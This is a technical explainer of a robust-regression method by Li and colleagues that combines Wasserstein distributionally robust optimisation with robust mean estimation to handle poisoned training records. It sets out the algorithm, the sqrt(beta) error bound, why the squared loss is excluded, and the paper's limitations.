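If features can move and labels cannot, the worst case has the form derived in the first section. For a loss whose slope in the prediction is at most $L$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,\xi)]+\rho L\|\theta\|_* .$$

The penalty contains no data, so an attacker cannot corrupt it. Only the average clean loss has to be estimated from the poisoned records.

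For the absolute loss, $L=1$ and

$$|\theta^\top x-y|=\max_{-1\le\alpha\le1}\alpha\,(\theta^\top x-y).$$

The best $\alpha$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and −1 if it is too low. Giving each record its own $\alpha_i$ turns the fit on $n$ records into

$$\min_\theta\max_{|\alpha_i|\le1}\ \theta^\top\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_ix_i\Big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iy_i+\rho\|\theta\|_* .$$

With the $\alpha_i$ held fixed, the best $\theta$ depends on the data only through the average of the vectors $\alpha_ix_i$. The algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

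1. Compute a robust estimate $\hat z$ of the average of $\alpha_ix_i$.
2. Update the coefficients (the primal variables) by minimising $\hat z^\top\theta+\rho\|\theta\|_*+\|\theta-\theta_{\rm old}\|^2/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step.
3. Update each dual variable $\alpha_i$ by adding a small multiple of $\theta^\top x_i-y_i$ and cutting the result off at −1 and 1.

In the first step, the algorithm uses $2\alpha_i-\alpha_i^{\rm old}$ in place of $\alpha_i$, a standard way to stabilise such alternating schemes. It outputs an average of the coefficients from all rounds. The number of rounds is of order $1/\sqrt\beta$ and does not depend on the number of records or features.

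The third step uses the raw records, including the poisoned ones. This is safe because each $\alpha_i$ depends only on its own record and on $\theta$, so a false record can corrupt only its own $\alpha_i$. In the next round, the share of false vectors $\alpha_ix_i$ is therefore still at most $\beta$. The proof uses this to show that the algorithm takes exactly the same steps as a hypothetical one that runs on well-behaved clean data with a slightly inaccurate average.

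Cleaning the features once at the start would not catch false labels. An attacker can make the fitted line too steep by raising labels where $x$ is large and lowering them where $x$ is very negative, without changing any features. The false labels show up only in the signs of the $\alpha_i$, and so in the vectors that the algorithm averages.

### How a robust mean estimator removes harmful points

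The median-of-means estimator is a simple way to average poisoned data when each record is a single number. It splits the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If more than half of the groups contain no poison, the attacker cannot move the median far. For example, if 40 of 1,000 records are false, splitting them into 100 groups of ten leaves at least 60 groups clean. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator Under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that this estimator is minimax optimal for distributions with finite variance, though not for those with light tails.

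Applying it to each coordinate of a long vector works less well, because the errors add up. With 100 features, an equal error in every coordinate gives a total error ten times as large. Li and colleagues instead use a filter that looks for suspicious directions:

1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and find the direction in which the points vary most.
3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
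4. Reduce the weights of the points with the highest scores in proportion to their scores, so that the most extreme point loses all its weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 until enough weight has gone, and return the last mean computed.

The filter works because a few points can shift an average much only if they lie far from the rest, and distant points increase the variance. If a share $\beta$ of the points lies at distance $D$ from the others, the mean shifts by $\beta D$ and the variance in that direction rises by about $\beta D^2$. If the poison adds no more than the clean variance $\sigma^2$, then $D\le\sigma/\sqrt\beta$ and the mean shifts by at most $\sigma\sqrt\beta$, which is $0.2\sigma$ when 4% of the points are poisoned.

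In the example, the poisoned records have $\alpha_i=1$ once the slope is clearly positive, so their $\alpha_ix_i$ is 50. Nearly all the other values lie between −3 and 3, and the plain average is about 2. The poisoned points score about $48^2=2304$ and lose all their weight in the first pass. A genuine value of −3 scores 25, so it loses at most about 1% of its weight.

The filter then goes on to downweight clean points. The main algorithm sets the filter's assumed share of bad points to $2\beta$, because the proof also counts some clean records with very large features as bad. The filter stops when the total weight falls below $1-4\beta$, so at 4% poison it removes at least 16% of the weight. If the clean variance is bounded, removing so small a share of the points shifts the mean by at most order $\sigma\sqrt\beta$.

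Checking the variance along different directions matters most when there are many features. Suppose the clean points have 100 independent standard normal coordinates, and the attacker puts 4% of the points at 10 on the first axis. Clean points are also about 10 from the origin, so distance does not reveal the poison. But the variance along the first axis is about 4.8, compared with about 1 along the others, so the filter detects the poison.

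Trimming by loss fails in this example. The plain average lies at 0.4 on the first axis. The poison's squared distance from it is about 92, while a typical clean point's is about 100, so discarding the 4% of points with the largest losses removes only clean ones. Li and colleagues use a similar construction against the algorithm of Zhai and colleagues, which trims the largest losses and then applies DRO to the rest. That algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and here repeated trimming can move the estimate further towards the poison.

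### An error of order √β

With high probability, the fitted coefficients $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sup_Q\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\hat\theta,\xi)]\ \le\ \min_\theta\sup_Q\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]+C\,L\,\sigma\sqrt\beta\,\|\theta^*\|,$$

where both suprema are over the ball around the clean distribution, $\theta^*$ contains the best coefficients, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the features in every direction. The constant $C$ has no stated value. The distance to the outliers does not appear, so moving the poison from 50 to 5,000 does not weaken the guarantee. The radius does not appear in the error term either, because the penalty is known exactly.

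Cutting $\beta$ from 4% to 1% reduces $\sqrt\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 and so halves the bound, for the same coefficients. The number of records required is of order $d/\beta$, up to logarithms, so it quadruples. With ten features, $d/\beta$ rises from 250 to 1,000. For the clean population, as opposed to the clean sample, the stated sample size also grows with the square of an upper limit on the size of the coefficients. (The proof of that version relies on a result for features of bounded length, which the variance assumption does not ensure. A standard argument using only the average squared length gives the same rate.)

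The $\sqrt\beta$ rate cannot be improved without further assumptions, as an example with $\rho=0$ shows. Suppose the only feature, $x$, is 0 in 96% of the clean records, 5 in 2% and −5 in 2%, so its variance is 1. Either every label is $2x$ or every label is $-2x$. An attacker overwrites the 4% of records with nonzero $x$, setting $x=0$ and $y=0$, so the two cases give identical files. A fitted slope of $\theta$ has a clean absolute loss of at least $0.2|\theta-2|$ in the first case and $0.2|\theta+2|$ in the second. Any learner therefore has a loss of at least 0.4 in one of the cases, while the right slope has a loss of zero. Since $\sigma\sqrt\beta\,\|\theta^*\|$ is also 0.4, $C$ must be at least 1.

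The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is small enough. The best intercept-only model has an objective at most $L\sigma\|\theta^*\|$ above the lowest possible value. The bound for the robust algorithm improves on this only if $C\sqrt\beta<1$, so $C$ must be below 5 at 4% poison and below 10 at 1%.

Stronger assumptions about the data might allow faster rates. For estimating a mean, a bound on fourth moments reduces the achievable error to order $\beta^{3/4}$, or about 0.03 at 1% poison, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues do not extend their regression result in this way. For linear support vector machines, they remove the dependence on the size of the coefficients by assuming that the features do not cluster around any plane through the origin. The error is then of order $\beta^{1/4}$, so halving it would require cutting the poison by a factor of 16.

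### Why the squared loss is excluded

The theory requires the loss to be a convex function of a linear prediction, with a bounded slope. The absolute loss, the Huber loss and the usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines all qualify. The squared loss does not, because its worst case over a $W_1$ ball is infinite if the data are unbounded, as the discussion of Farokhi's penalty showed.

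In the table's example, the slope is 2, the radius is 0.1, and the moved records start on the regression line.

| Share moved | Distance moved | Rise in average absolute loss | Rise in average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 40,000 |

The transport cost is 0.1 in every row. Squared-loss DRO over this ball would therefore set every slope to zero, because moved features have no effect only when all slopes are zero. Li and colleagues prove the same for any loss that grows faster than linearly, if the features can move without limit.

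With $W_2$, the squared loss has a finite worst case, but its formula contains the square root of an average over all records. The algorithm does not apply here because it requires a plain average with one term for each record. A modeller who wants something close to least squares can use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals.

Robustness to bad labels is a separate reason to avoid the squared loss. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) uses the absolute loss for Wasserstein DRO because large residuals affect it less.

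### Corrupted labels

The guarantee covers false labels in the training data. The attacker may overwrite whole records, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the clean labels behave. A label enters the coefficient update only through $\alpha_i$, which lies between $-L$ and $L$, so even an absurd label has limited influence. The main result does not cover later changes in the labels, though a footnote allows for them by adding the usual label term to the penalty.

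The algorithm's step sizes depend on the distance from the starting point to the best coefficients, which the modeller does not know. Li and colleagues suggest running it with several guesses of this distance and keeping the result with the lowest robustly estimated loss. Their error bound for this comparison assumes that the losses vary no more than the predictions do, which is false if the labels are noisy. If the noise in house prices has a standard deviation of £100,000, the uncertainty in each estimated loss with 4% of the data poisoned could be around £20,000, enough to hide real differences between the candidates. Comparing $\ell(\theta,\xi)-\ell(0,\xi)$ instead solves the problem, because this difference is at most $L|\theta^\top x|$ however noisy the label is.

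The penalty also needs a small correction to exclude the intercept. The paper adds a constant feature equal to 1 and penalises its coefficient along with the slopes, but the intercept should be left out because no real shift in the features changes that constant. The intercept also counts towards $\|\theta^*\|$ in the error bound, which can make the bound very large for data such as house prices. Subtracting the median label before fitting would largely avoid this.

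The modeller still has to supply $\beta$. If the true share of poison exceeds $\beta$, the guarantee no longer applies, and if $\beta$ is set too high, the filter removes more genuine records than necessary. Even with the right value, a real group smaller than a share $\beta$ of the population has little protection, because the attacker can overwrite all its records.

### Missing experiments and related proposals

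The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how large $C$ is in practice, whether the filter does better than the trimming methods on real data, or how well the algorithm withstands the regression attacks described earlier, such as those of Jagielski and colleagues.

*Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* (ICML 2026) also separates the two problems. It first uses a statistical step to reduce the influence of suspicious examples, then a geometric step to protect against changes to the inputs, such as rotated images. One reason for this approach is the risk that robust training can treat unusual but valid examples as harmful.

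The attacker may instead overwrite some training records and move the rest slightly. The strong contamination model does not cover this, since every record may have changed. For estimating a mean, Li and colleagues cite a result by Pittas and Pensia with an error of order $\sigma\sqrt\beta+\rho$, where $\rho$ now bounds the average movement in the training data. For more general learning problems, the conference talk *Robust learning with local and global adversarial corruptions* proposes cleaning the data first and then applying transport-based DRO. The ball in that method has to cover small errors already in the training data, whereas the ball Li and colleagues use covers changes after the fit.
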